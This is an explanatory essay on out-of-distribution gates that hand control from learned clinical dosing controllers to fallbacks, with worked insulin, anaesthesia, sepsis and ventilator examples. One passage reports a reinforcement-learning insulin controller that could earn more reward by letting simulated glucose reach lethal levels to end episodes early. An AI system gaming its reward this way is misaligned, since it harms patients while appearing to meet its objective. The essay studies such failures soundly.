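# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety gate for learned clinical controllers

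## Learned clinical controllers and the out-of-distribution gate

A learned clinical controller is a program that sets a patient's treatment, such as an insulin dose or the rate of an anaesthetic infusion, by a rule learned from data. The rule is usually a neural network, and the data usually come from simulated patients or the records of past ones. An out-of-distribution (OOD) gate is a safety mechanism that computes, at every step, a score for how far the patient's current condition lies from the training data. When the score is too high, the gate hands control to a simpler, conservative controller, a fixed protocol or a clinician. OOD means unlike the training data by some stated measure, and much of the trouble with these gates comes from treating it as if it meant dangerous.

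### The treatment loop

Automated insulin delivery, also called the artificial pancreas, is the easiest example to follow. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which harms health over years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to coma or death.

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system made up of a glucose sensor under the skin, a control algorithm and an insulin pump. Every few minutes the sensor sends a reading to the algorithm, which combines it with recent readings and doses to form the state. The algorithm calculates a dose from the state, and the pump delivers it under the skin. Glucose changes in response, and the algorithm receives the new level in later readings.

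The loop is slow because rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and peaks after one to two hours. The sensor adds to the delay because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which trails blood glucose. *Closed‐Loop Bioelectronic Artificial Pancreas Patch*, a study in rats and pigs, cites an estimate of 5 to 20 minutes for this lag. CamAPS FX, a commercial system, adjusts insulin every 8 to 12 minutes, according to the crossover trial *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*. The system therefore makes several more decisions before the first has had its full effect, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

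Most commercial systems calculate the dose with a hand-designed algorithm. Some base it on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. Others forecast glucose with a mathematical model and choose the dose with the best forecast. A learned controller replaces that algorithm but uses the same sensor and pump. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes one whose state contains four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, 96 numbers in all.

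Anaesthesia uses the same control loop at a faster pace. In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020) used a neural network to set the infusion of propofol, a common anaesthetic, every five seconds. The network's state has only four numbers, including the difference between the measured and desired depth of unconsciousness. Both groups tested their controllers only on simulated patients.

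### Learning to dose by trial and error

Both controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. The mapping from state to action is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, not just the reward at the next step. This suits insulin dosing because a dose that looks harmless now can cause problems two hours later.

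Designers choose the reward, and a poor choice can train a controller to do harm. Fox and colleagues score each moment with a clinical risk function that treats a glucose reading of 70 mg/dL as no better than one of 280, because glucose can drop quickly and low glucose is the more urgent threat. These rewards are never positive, so a program could increase its total by ending the simulated episode as soon as possible, which it can do by letting glucose reach a lethal extreme. They had to add a penalty of 100,000 points for ending an episode that way.

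Learning by trial and error also takes many trials. *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2023) reports that the personalised policies of Fox and colleagues were trained on 7,000 simulated days (more than 19 years), and those of another group on 1,530 days. A policy doses badly early in training, and Emerson and colleagues say it would be unethical to let one practise on a patient for years with no guarantee of safety. A simulated day takes under two seconds according to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of glucose monitoring and control, so a simulator can run 7,000 days in less than four hours.

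Another route is offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of past states, doses and outcomes without trying any actions of its own during training. This avoids experimenting on patients, but the data cover only what earlier clinicians or algorithms did. Emerson and colleagues warn that in a state unlike the data, the method can overestimate an action's value and pick a poor dose. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines the two routes. It fits simulators to real intensive-care records for sepsis and to a synthetic dataset for acute low blood pressure, then trains policies in those simulators.

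### What a simulated patient contains

The standard simulator for type 1 diabetes is the UVA/Padova model, from the universities of Virginia and Padua. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* reports that it has 13 differential equations, with 36 physiological parameters for each virtual patient. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), the equations model how a meal passes through the stomach and gut into the blood, how the liver releases glucose, how muscle and fat take it up under the influence of insulin, and how insulin moves from under the skin into the bloodstream. The 2013 version added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Users can attach a model of a particular sensor and pump.

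The software creates each virtual patient by drawing parameters at random from a distribution meant to imitate the diabetic population. The full set has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin algorithms, as *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes.

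When a controller is trained in the simulator, the simulator is its training distribution. It determines which states the controller encounters, how often, and how one state leads to the next, so what it leaves out matters here too. The 2013 version discards any virtual patient whose parameters lie beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average, so it doesn't represent people with very unusual physiology. Its parameters also stay constant through the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the same meal therefore produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner.

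The FDA had accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator for a single meal only, and Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledge that longer simulations would not be realistic. Fox and colleagues nonetheless trained for thousands of days on an open-source edition of the 2008 model. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, later added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many patients see towards morning. When Emerson and colleagues surveyed glucose simulators in 2023, almost all still lacked exercise, stress and illness.

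### Why a network always returns a dose

A neural network is a chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so it returns a number for any numerical input and has no output that means "no answer". In the controller of Fox and colleagues, the last step restricts the result to an allowed range, from no insulin to roughly a normal meal dose. This limit is sensible, but it also means that a nonsensical state produces a dose that looks like any other. The network also outputs a spread around the dose, but the spread is used for exploration during training, and Fox and colleagues drop it when they test the policy.

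Research outside medicine describes two different ways that neural networks respond to unusual inputs. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the output of such a network becomes a straight line almost as soon as the input leaves the training range, whatever curve it followed inside. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident far from their training data. The propofol controller of Schamberg and colleagues is in effect a small ReLU classifier with two classes, "infuse" and "do not infuse". In its best-performing mode, the probability of "infuse" sets the pump rate, so unwarranted confidence would run the pump at full rate or stop it.

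*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a milder pattern, in which outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For an insulin dosing network, that might be an average dose, which could harm a patient whose glucose is already low. In the propofol controller, the drift might bring the probability near one half. That would indicate uncertainty in an ordinary classifier, but here it would run the pump at half speed.

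Both pictures concern inputs far from the training data, so neither settles what happens at the bedside, where inputs have a limited range. The glucose sensor in Fox and colleagues' set-up, for example, reports only values from 40 to 400 mg/dL. An unusual clinical state is more often an unusual combination of ordinary values. For more direct evidence, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a diabetes simulator to test eight learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Policies that stayed within the limits on the training patients frequently broke them on simulated patients not used in training.

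### The gate as a rule

The gate supplies the warning that the network lacks. Write *s* for the state, *π(s)* for the learned controller's dose, *f(s)* for the fallback's dose, *u(s)* for the OOD score and *τ* for the threshold. At each step:

- dose = *π(s)* if *u(s)* ≤ *τ*
- dose = *f(s)* if *u(s)* > *τ*

The out-of-distribution score might be a distance to the training examples or the disagreement among several networks, and it can use the last transition as well as the current state. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies almost the same rule to power grids, sending any state whose uncertainty reaches the threshold to a conservative optimisation routine. The hope in medicine is that such a switch will limit the damage from the sim-to-real gap, the differences between simulated and real patients that change how a controller performs.

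Suppose an insulin controller has a gate with a threshold of 3.0 (all numbers here are made up). At 15:00 the sensor reads 148 mg/dL. Glucose has been falling gently since lunch because of the lunchtime insulin. The training data contained thousands of afternoons like this, so the out-of-distribution score is 1.2. The learned controller proposes 0.1 units, and because the score is below the threshold, the gate lets the dose through and the pump delivers it. Five minutes later, a new reading replaces the oldest one in the state, and the calculation starts again.

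At 17:30 the same person is half an hour into a bicycle ride. Glucose has dropped from 150 to 95 in 25 minutes, with very little insulin at work. Neither is unusual by itself, but the simulator did not include exercise, so in training a fall that steep came only after a large dose. The score is 4.6, so the gate discards the learned controller's proposal and sends the fallback's dose instead. Under a simple protocol, that might be no insulin until glucose stops falling.

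The score shows only that training gives little reason to trust the learned dose in this state. It does not show that the dose is wrong, because the gate never compared the two proposals, and the learned controller might also have chosen zero.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and dangerous

The bicycle ride is at once unfamiliar to the controller, hard to forecast and risky for the rider. One number cannot stand for all three, though cases like this can make it seem sufficient.

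A state is unfamiliar when it differs from the training data, but it may be neither dangerous nor hard to predict. Schamberg and colleagues trained on simulated patients of 50 to 100 kg, so a gate that also took body weight as an input could flag a patient of 104 kg. It could do so even if the patient had been at exactly the desired depth of unconsciousness for half an hour on a steady infusion, with nothing going wrong and hardly any doubt about the patient's state five seconds later.

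Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, separate unfamiliarity from uncertainty in a purely mathematical test. A model that had recovered the exact rule behind the data could answer 56.3% of the queries far from that data. Distance scores ranked those answerable queries as the most uncertain, while ensembles, groups of networks whose disagreement measures doubt, were confident and wrong on them. Nobody has the exact rule for a human body, so a clinical controller will usually be unreliable far from its data. But the 104 kg patient is not far from the data, and a range check would still flag them.

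A prediction can be uncertain even in a familiar state, because several outcomes remain plausible. Fox and colleagues' controller receives no meal announcements, and its simulated patients eat varying amounts at varying times. Shortly before lunch, with glucose steady at a healthy 120 mg/dL, the patient's state is well represented in the training data. Yet glucose an hour later could be almost unchanged or far higher, depending on what the patient eats. More data of the same kind would not remove this uncertainty. An OOD score based on distance from the training data would correctly be low here, but a gate triggered by the total spread of the forecast would take over before every meal.

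A state is dangerous when the patient is close to harm, regardless of what the training data contained. Suppose a patient's glucose is 58 mg/dL and still falling after too large an insulin dose. Fox and colleagues let simulated episodes run until glucose falls below 10 mg/dL, so a controller can encounter this situation many times in training. The state is then familiar, and the prediction that glucose will keep falling is a confident one. The patient needs sugar immediately, but an OOD gate would not trigger and would pass on whatever dose the learned controller proposed.

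Catching that case requires a rule based on the patient's condition rather than on the data. Kwon and colleagues' simulated system has a rule that blocks all insulin and calls for rescue carbohydrate when glucose is below 60 mg/dL, without using any model or training set. Autonomous vehicles and robots have more elaborate versions. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes switching logic that computes which states the system could reach within a short time and hands control from the learned controller to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe, even if the learned controller has often encountered the current state.

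## Which differences between simulator and patient a gate can catch

The appeal of an OOD gate is that developers might not have to wait for a perfect simulator. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, warn that a policy which generalises beyond clinical expertise can recommend harmful treatment. A gate that reliably stopped such recommendations would limit the harm an imperfect simulator can do. Set out as premises, the argument is:

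1. In states like those in its training, the learned controller doses acceptably.
2. When the patient moves away from such states, the gate triggers in time to prevent harm.
3. The fallback is acceptable in the states where it takes over.
4. Therefore the controller and gate together are acceptable for patients, even though the simulator is imperfect.

This argument is only about safety. A gate that triggered at every step would satisfy it, even though the patient would always be on the fallback controller.

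### What the premises need

The fallback has to be acceptable in the states where the gate triggers, and good average performance doesn't show that it is. Withholding insulin suits a cyclist whose glucose is falling, but it is the wrong response for someone whose glucose is at 320 mg/dL and rising because the pump's tube has come loose. Both people may be equally far from the training data.

To trigger in time, a gate needs a score that rises for the departures that matter and enough lead time (the time between the trigger and the harm that would otherwise occur) for the fallback to work. A gate that triggers when glucose is at 75 mg/dL and dropping fast may be right to trigger but too late, because insulin already under the skin keeps working.

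I think most of the problems are with the claim that the controller is reliable in familiar states, even though it seems the safest of the three because the controller only has to repeat what it did well in training. "Familiar" here means only that the patient's measurements resemble the training data. For the controller to be reliable, the real patient must also respond as the simulated patients did, and the reward must have measured something that is good for the patient, but an OOD score on the current state checks neither condition.

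*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) assumes that the real system is one of the simulated systems the learner trains on, though the learner doesn't know which one. For insulin dosing, this would mean that one of the virtual patients responds exactly as the actual patient does, both on ordinary days and during an infection, but most glucose simulators leave out illness.

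### Four kinds of difference

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the sim-to-real gap as a controller's performance in simulation minus its performance in the real environment, on the same measure. If an insulin controller kept simulated patients in range 80% of the time and real ones 68%, the gap would be 12 percentage points. The paper traces such losses to four sources: what the controller observes, what its actions do, how the state changes, and what the reward counts. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) uses the same four categories. Neither paper is about medicine, so the clinical examples in the table are illustrations, not findings.

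A score on a single state compares the current measurements with those in the training data. A score on transitions compares the latest change in those measurements with the change expected from the training data for that state and dose.

| Difference | Clinical example | Score on a single state | Score on transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A glucose sensor falsely drops from 140 to 60 mg/dL in five minutes | Yes, if the state includes recent readings | Yes |
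| Observation | A sensor always reads 30 mg/dL too high | Rarely | Rarely |
| Action | A blocked tube stops insulin that the pump records as delivered | Only later, through the history in the state | Yes, after a delay |
| Dynamics | An infection makes insulin less effective | Only later, through the history in the state | Sometimes, after a delay |
| Reward | Training rewarded a better risk score, but the patient's survival is what matters | No | No |

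According to Liu and colleagues, observation differences arise because simulators often supply complete, clean signals, while real signals are partial, noisy or late. Sensors also differ in resolution and calibration. A sudden false drop in a glucose reading is easy to catch because real glucose cannot change that fast. A constant error is much harder to catch. A sensor that always reads 30 mg/dL too high turns a true 90 into an ordinary 120, and the changes between readings stay the same because the error cancels out. The controller then doses for a glucose level the patient does not have. A separate measurement, such as a finger-prick blood test, would expose the error, but a score computed from the faulty sensor's readings would probably miss it.

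Data processing can also hide an unusual patient from the gate. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) sorts patients' measurements into a fixed number of clusters and uses the cluster as the state. An outlier is assigned to the nearest cluster even if it fits poorly. A gate that received only the cluster's label would miss the outlier, so it needs the measurements from before the clustering.

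Action differences include doses that arrive late, in the wrong amount or not at all. If an insulin pump's tube is blocked, the patient's state and the recorded dose both look normal until glucose fails to fall. An infection would produce much the same data, so the score cannot identify the cause. The right fallback depends on the cause, because more insulin might help a patient with an infection but would not get through a blocked tube, and somebody would have to check the pump.

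Treatment records can differ from the treatment patients actually received. The same sepsis study warns that missing treatment data can make clinicians appear to have done less than they did. Suppose a patient recovers after two litres of fluid but the record shows only one. The program learns to associate the recovery with one litre and may later recommend one litre to a patient who needs two. That patient's state would be familiar, so a check on the state alone would not flag the problem. A transition score might rise when the patient improves less than predicted, but only if the error was common enough in the records to affect the prediction.

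Neither kind of score can detect differences in reward. Sepsis researchers do not agree on what to reward. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), the program receives a reward only at the final step, positive if the patient survives and negative otherwise. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, describes other studies that reward 90-day survival or use clinical risk scores with varying weights. Wang and colleagues base their reward on an approximation of a standard organ-failure score and penalize the use of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. They monitor lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, separately from the reward.

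A controller could therefore earn a high reward while lactate climbs. The state and next state don't show whether the designers rewarded the right thing, so even a perfect OOD score would stay low while the controller optimized for the wrong goal. People have to find this error by comparing patients' outcomes with the goals of treatment. The exception is a reward difference caused by another fault. Liu and colleagues point out that a delayed or badly executed action changes the outcome and therefore the reward. A transition score might catch that fault.

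### When a familiar state misleads

Differences in dynamics most seriously challenge the claim that the controller is reliable in familiar states. Suppose a woman's glucose has been level at 180 mg/dL for an hour, with little insulin at work (the numbers are made up). The training data contain thousands of states like this. The learned controller proposes one unit of insulin, which lowered glucose by about 40 mg/dL in the simulated patients. But she is coming down with an infection, and her body is releasing stress hormones, so insulin now has half its usual effect. Every number in the state could have come from a day when she was healthy, so the OOD score is low, as it should be for a familiar state, but the dose is too small.

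Feedback reduces the error because the controller receives another high reading five minutes later and can add more insulin. This is a large part of why closed-loop systems work at all with imperfect models. But feedback also creates a second risk, that glucose will fall too low as the infection clears, because insulin regains its effect while the larger doses given during the illness are still acting.

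Infection is one case of a general problem. *Medical world models*, a review of patient simulators by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes clinical observations as partial measurements of the patient's condition. Wang and colleagues point out that two patients with identical measurements can therefore respond differently to the same drug, yet a policy trained on the whole population gives them the same dose. More data from patients with the same measurements would not help a state-based gate here, because what differs between the two patients is missing from both the training data and the bedside readings.

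### What the next few readings can reveal

Although the infection does not show in the state at 15:00, it does show in later readings. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, state formally that when a hidden condition influences outcomes, the history of measurements and actions carries information about it. A transition score uses that information by comparing each prediction with the reading that follows.

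Suppose, for simplicity, that the woman with the infection receives no more insulin after the first unit. At 15:10 the insulin has barely started to work, so there is nothing to compare yet. By 15:30 the model predicts a glucose fall of 4 mg/dL and the sensor shows a fall of 2, a difference that sensor noise easily hides. By 16:30 the predicted fall is 24 and the actual fall is 12, and the model has overestimated the fall at each of the last several readings. A score that adds up errors over time could now trigger the gate.

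A score on single states can also do some of this, but only if each state includes enough history, not just the current reading. The four-hour state in Fox and colleagues' controller eventually contains a dose followed by a smaller fall than expected, a combination that may be rare in the training data.

Delay limits the gate's usefulness. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 18 decisions between 15:00 and 16:30, before the data justify an intervention. That may be tolerable when glucose is too high, but it is less so during recovery, when the evidence that insulin sensitivity is returning is a fall in glucose that earlier insulin has already started.

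A more awkward limit is that other events can explain the same readings. When meals are unannounced, as in Fox and colleagues' simulations, the training data include many doses that seem to do little because food was arriving at the same time. Half a biscuit might explain the woman's shortfall of 12 mg/dL. A transition score has to allow for unannounced food or it would trigger at every snack, but then it has to treat her readings as normal. Overnight readings are easier to interpret because nobody is eating, but the gate could have to wait hours for them.

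Variety in the training data has a similar effect. If some virtual patients are naturally less sensitive to insulin, an infected patient's transitions may look like theirs, and the score stays low. This is harmless if the controller has learned to recognise low sensitivity from the history and raise the dose. But if it has learned only one compromise dose for all patients, the infected patient gets the wrong dose and the gate gives no warning.

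The irregular timing of hospital measurements also makes this harder. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual model of treatment ignores the time between measurements, so it cannot distinguish a change over one hour from the same change over six. A transition score built on such a model could raise false alarms after long intervals and miss dangerous changes after short ones.

### The time-shift error in sepsis research

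The infection example is invented, but research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, provides a documented error on familiar states. In 2026 Shengpu Tang and colleagues reported that 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis had misaligned time in their data. According to Emory University, where Tang works, these included the group's own earlier work.

The error comes from cutting hospital records into windows of equal length. Researchers summarise the patient's vital signs in each window as the state and the treatments in the same window as the action. But the summary exists only at the end of the window, after the treatment has happened. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 12:15, a nurse starts a vasopressor at 12:30, and the pressure is normal from 13:00. The window from 12:00 to 16:00 shows a nearly normal average pressure together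 with a vasopressor. A program trained on it learns that clinicians gave the drug to somebody with nearly normal pressure, when they gave it because the pressure was low.

Tang and colleagues measured the flaw's consequences in simulations based on real clinical data. Policies with the flaw recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. They did not change simulated mortality, while correcting the flaw cut it by 8 to 10%. The correction only shifts the action index by one step, so that each state is paired with the treatment that came after it.

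A gate built from the same records would very likely miss the problem. At the bedside, software summarises the last four hours just as it did for the training data, so the state looks familiar and the gate passes on the controller's advice. But the training data are wrong about which treatment followed that state. According to Emory University, the researchers warn that the flaw also stays hidden in testing if the test data have the same misalignment. A developer who validated the gate on held-out records would find low out-of-distribution scores and apparently good results.

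A transition score is somewhat more likely to catch the misalignment, because in live use the treatment starts after the state is observed, so its full effect arrives later than the misaligned data would predict. But if the gate's software logs live treatment in the same windows, it repeats the mistake and the errors cancel. Even with correct logging, each comparison takes four hours, a long time in sepsis.

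The correction does not remove every timing problem either. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined records of real intensive-care patients on continuous insulin infusions, using states from the window before each action. When a glucose measurement and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell in the same window, their order was reversed in over 70% of cases, so a high reading that had prompted more insulin appeared to result from it. Averaging within windows also hid many episodes of high and low glucose.

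Frost and colleagues then tested how this affects controllers, using 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained program played the clinician, making decisions at irregular intervals, and they used three offline learning methods to train controllers on its records. Controllers trained on resampled records performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the originals. With four-hour windows, all three methods produced controllers that did worse than the simulated clinician. Yet a standard retrospective check on the windowed records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the controllers achieved.

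They did not test a gate, but the failure of that check suggests a gate might fail too, because both evaluate a controller against the same processed records. Resampling is also common. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data, and 45 relied only on retrospective evaluation.

A gate does seem able to catch one failure in the same experiment. When Frost and colleagues filled in the records so that a two-hour infusion became twelve separate ten-minute decisions, the retrospective estimates stayed fairly accurate, but the controllers still did worse than those trained on the original records. They suspect that small errors carried the controllers into states missing from the training data, where they made further errors. If so, an OOD score should rise as the controllers enter those states.

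### Errors that experiments can correct

A gate can limit the use of a bad simulator, but someone still has to improve the simulator. Parikh and colleagues work out when experiments would help with this. In their model, the world has a measured part and a hidden part, and the simulator, which represents only the measured part, has an error that they split into two parts.

*Calibration-deployment shift* occurs when the hidden part relates to the measurements differently in the simulator's data than in real use. One cause is confounding. Clinicians may give more vasopressors to patients who look worse in ways that nobody records, so a simulator fitted to the records can make the drug seem harmful. More records of the same kind would repeat the bias. A pilot study that assigned treatment at random, using only the recorded measurements, would remove the link between unrecorded severity and treatment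 and reveal the drug's actual effect for the states and treatments it covered.

*Misspecification* is error in the form of the simulator's equations. A glucose model with no term for exercise cannot reproduce the effect of a bicycle ride, whatever its parameter values. Parikh and colleagues show that no amount of further interaction removes this error. That holds only while the equations stay the same. Developers can add a term for exercise, but they have to know that it is missing.

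The size of the possible damage depends on how far ahead the controller plans. Let *γ* be the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and let *N* = 1/(1 − *γ*) be the effective planning horizon in steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference between a policy's value in simulation and in reality, with the hidden part averaged out, is at most

2*N* × (reward error) + 2*γN*² × (dynamics error)

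Each error is the sum of a shift part and a misspecification part. For an insulin controller that plans four hours ahead in five-minute steps, *N* is 48. The multiplier is 96 for reward error and 4,512 for dynamics error, because an error in predicting the next state carries into every later prediction. These are worst-case figures and real losses may be far smaller, but the large dynamics multiplier is why modest dynamics errors in familiar states deserve attention.

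Developers need to know the ratio of shift to misspecification, because the total error does not show which one dominates. If shift dominates, a randomised pilot can improve the controller in the familiar states where the gate gives no protection. If misspecification dominates, a pilot will not fix the simulator in its current form, and the developers need better equations or a narrower use for the controller.

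These results are mathematical, with simulated examples about vending machines and mobile HIV testing, and their assumptions fit some patients better than others. The main analysis assumes that the distribution of hidden conditions stays fixed within an episode of use. It also assumes that past hidden differences fade, so it neglects the error from ignoring history. An infection that starts on the second day of treatment and lasts a week fits both assumptions poorly.

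Parikh and colleagues also prove a limit on detection that applies to any gate, whatever score it uses. If two patient populations differ only in how they respond to treatments that the controller never chooses, their records are statistically identical, and no detector can tell them apart until somebody tries one of those treatments. For example, a sepsis controller that never starts vasopressors early produces no evidence on whether starting early would save lives. Every prediction about the treatments it does give may come true, and the OOD score may stay low, while patients miss out on a better treatment. Finding out requires giving some patients a treatment that the simulator predicts is worse, and if the simulator is right, those patients will have received worse care.

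## Choosing how to measure unfamiliarity

Every OOD score compares something in the patient's data with something in the training data. The designer has to choose what to compare before choosing a formula, and that choice determines much of what the gate will miss.

### What to compare, and with what

A gate can compare trajectories, which are longer stretches of readings and doses, with the training data, as well as single states and transitions. Suppose an insulin controller keeps overcorrecting, so that glucose swings between 90 and 190 mg/dL every few hours. Each state is ordinary, and each rise or fall follows from the doses before it, but the trajectory as a whole is unlike the training data because the swings repeat so regularly.

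Suppose a fault delivers every glucose reading 25 minutes late. The curve keeps its usual shape, so checking the glucose trajectory alone won't reveal the fault. The comparison has to include the insulin doses, because the delay makes glucose seem to respond to them too late.

Comparing long trajectories that include everything requires far more data than comparing a few values. A pair of values for glucose and active insulin has thousands of close matches in a large training set. But the four-hour state of Fox and colleagues' controller has 96 numbers, and few states agree closely on all 96. Most states then look somewhat unfamiliar, so the strange ones are harder to pick out.

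Researchers also disagree about which differences should count as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term OOD for severe changes in how a system responds, and treats sensor noise as a separate problem. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) also counts states that were rare in training. A clinical gate needs to cover sensor faults too, because a wrong insulin dose is just as harmful when a false reading causes it.

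"Training data" can mean everything the controller encountered while learning, including the results of its early mistakes, or only the states it visits once training is over. Haider and colleagues fit their detector to data from the finished policy. The choice determines whether the patient at 58 mg/dL and falling counts as familiar. The controller encountered that state during training, but a good finished controller rarely lets glucose fall that low, so the state looks unfamiliar compared with data from the finished policy. Using such data makes the gate more cautious, but its score no longer measures how much training the controller has had in a given state.

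The data does not define where the device is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* separates the conditions a system is meant for from the subset its model covers. A child wearing a pump designed for adults is outside the intended use, and a simple age check handles that better than a learned score. An adult marathon runner may be within the intended use but missing from the data, which is the case OOD scores are for. The review also describes a third problem, regions with enough data where the model still learned badly. The distance to the training data is correctly low there, so it gives no warning.

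### Distance to similar cases

The most direct score is the distance to similar training examples:

*u(s)* = distance from *s* to its *k*-th nearest training state

Nearest-neighbour distance needs no model and no assumption about the shape of the data, but the software has to store the training states and search them at every step. With *k* = 1, one faulty record can make every state near it look familiar, so designers usually choose a larger *k*. The variables also need a common scale. Otherwise a 40 mg/dL difference in glucose counts forty times as much as a one-unit difference in insulin.

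Kernel density estimation is a similar but smoother method. It places a small bump on every training state, adds the bumps to estimate the density *p(s)*, and uses −log *p(s)* as the unfamiliarity score. Both methods get worse as the number of variables grows.

Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, applied the nearest-neighbour idea to real patient records. They built a simulator of patients on ventilators from 70% of 10,633 intensive-care stays at one hospital. Each observation holds three hours of heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, the ventilator settings of the two previous hours, and the patient's age and sex. When a controller proposes a setting, the simulator finds the 100 most similar observations and keeps those in which clinicians chose the same setting. If there are none, it flags the action as anomalous.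 Unlike a score on the state alone, this check covers the proposed treatment as well as the patient.

For severely ill simulated patients, a policy that imitated the recorded clinicians triggered the flag in 2% of treatment courses. Chang and Kuo also trained seven learned controllers on 3,877 stays from a second database, which covers more than 200 hospitals. Six triggered the flag in 6 to 8% of courses. The seventh triggered it in 69% and was also far worse than the others at getting patients ready to breathe without the ventilator. The check therefore identified a bad controller, but the patients were simulated and nobody used the flag to hand over control.

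The method is flawed as a gate because it always finds 100 neighbours, however far away they are. A patient unlike anyone in the records would pass if at least one of those neighbours had received the proposed setting. Limiting the distance would fix this, but it would also flag more patients, because the records cover few of the possible observations. Chang and Kuo estimate 5 × 10¹³ possible observations, and they had 368,169 training pairs. They warn that the check may flag rare but valid treatments.

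Chang and Kuo compared the distributions in the two databases using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.035 for heart rate and 0.041 for breathing rate, but 0.100 for the oxygen fraction and 0.161 for the breathing rate set on the ventilator. The hospitals differed more in how they set the ventilator than in these vital signs. An unfamiliarity score that includes past treatment could therefore trigger in a new hospital mainly because its staff treat patients differently. That does not mean the patient is unusual, but it may still be a good reason for caution, since a controller trained on one hospital's practices has little evidence about another's.

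Data cleaning can hide an unusual patient from the gate, as clustering can in sepsis data. Chang and Kuo removed values they considered implausible, such as heart rates above 180, and filled gaps by repeating the last reading. This is reasonable for building a simulator, but a gate that took live data through the same filter would never receive a true heart rate of 190, and a patient whose sensor had come off would look stable.

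### Distance that allows for correlation

Mahalanobis distance summarises the training data by a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. For a state *x*, training mean *μ* and covariance Σ, the squared distance is

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

With two variables this becomes simple arithmetic. Let *g* and *i* be glucose and active insulin, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, and let *ρ* be their correlation. Then

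*d*² = (*g*² − 2*ρgi* + *i*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training glucose has a mean of 140 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 40, and active insulin has a mean of 2 units and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.6 because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high. A patient with a glucose of 80 and 4 units active has *g* = −1.5 and *i* = 2, so the squared distance is (2.25 + 3.6 + 4) / 0.64 = 15.4. For another patient with a glucose of 200 and the same 4 units, *g* = 1.5 and the squared distance is (2.25 − 3.6 + 4) / 0.64 = 4.1.

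If the data follow a normal distribution, 99% of training states have a squared distance below 9.2. Only the first patient exceeds that limit. Checking each variable separately would treat the two patients alike, because no single value is extreme in either state. The first patient's combination of values is unusual because in training that much insulin usually went with high glucose.

The first patient is also in danger, because 4 units of insulin will lower a glucose of 80 much further. A third patient, with a glucose of 200 and no active insulin, has *g* = 1.5 and *i* = −2 and gets the same score of 15.4, but probably needs insulin. As with the cyclist and the loose pump tube, the score does not show which fallback is right.

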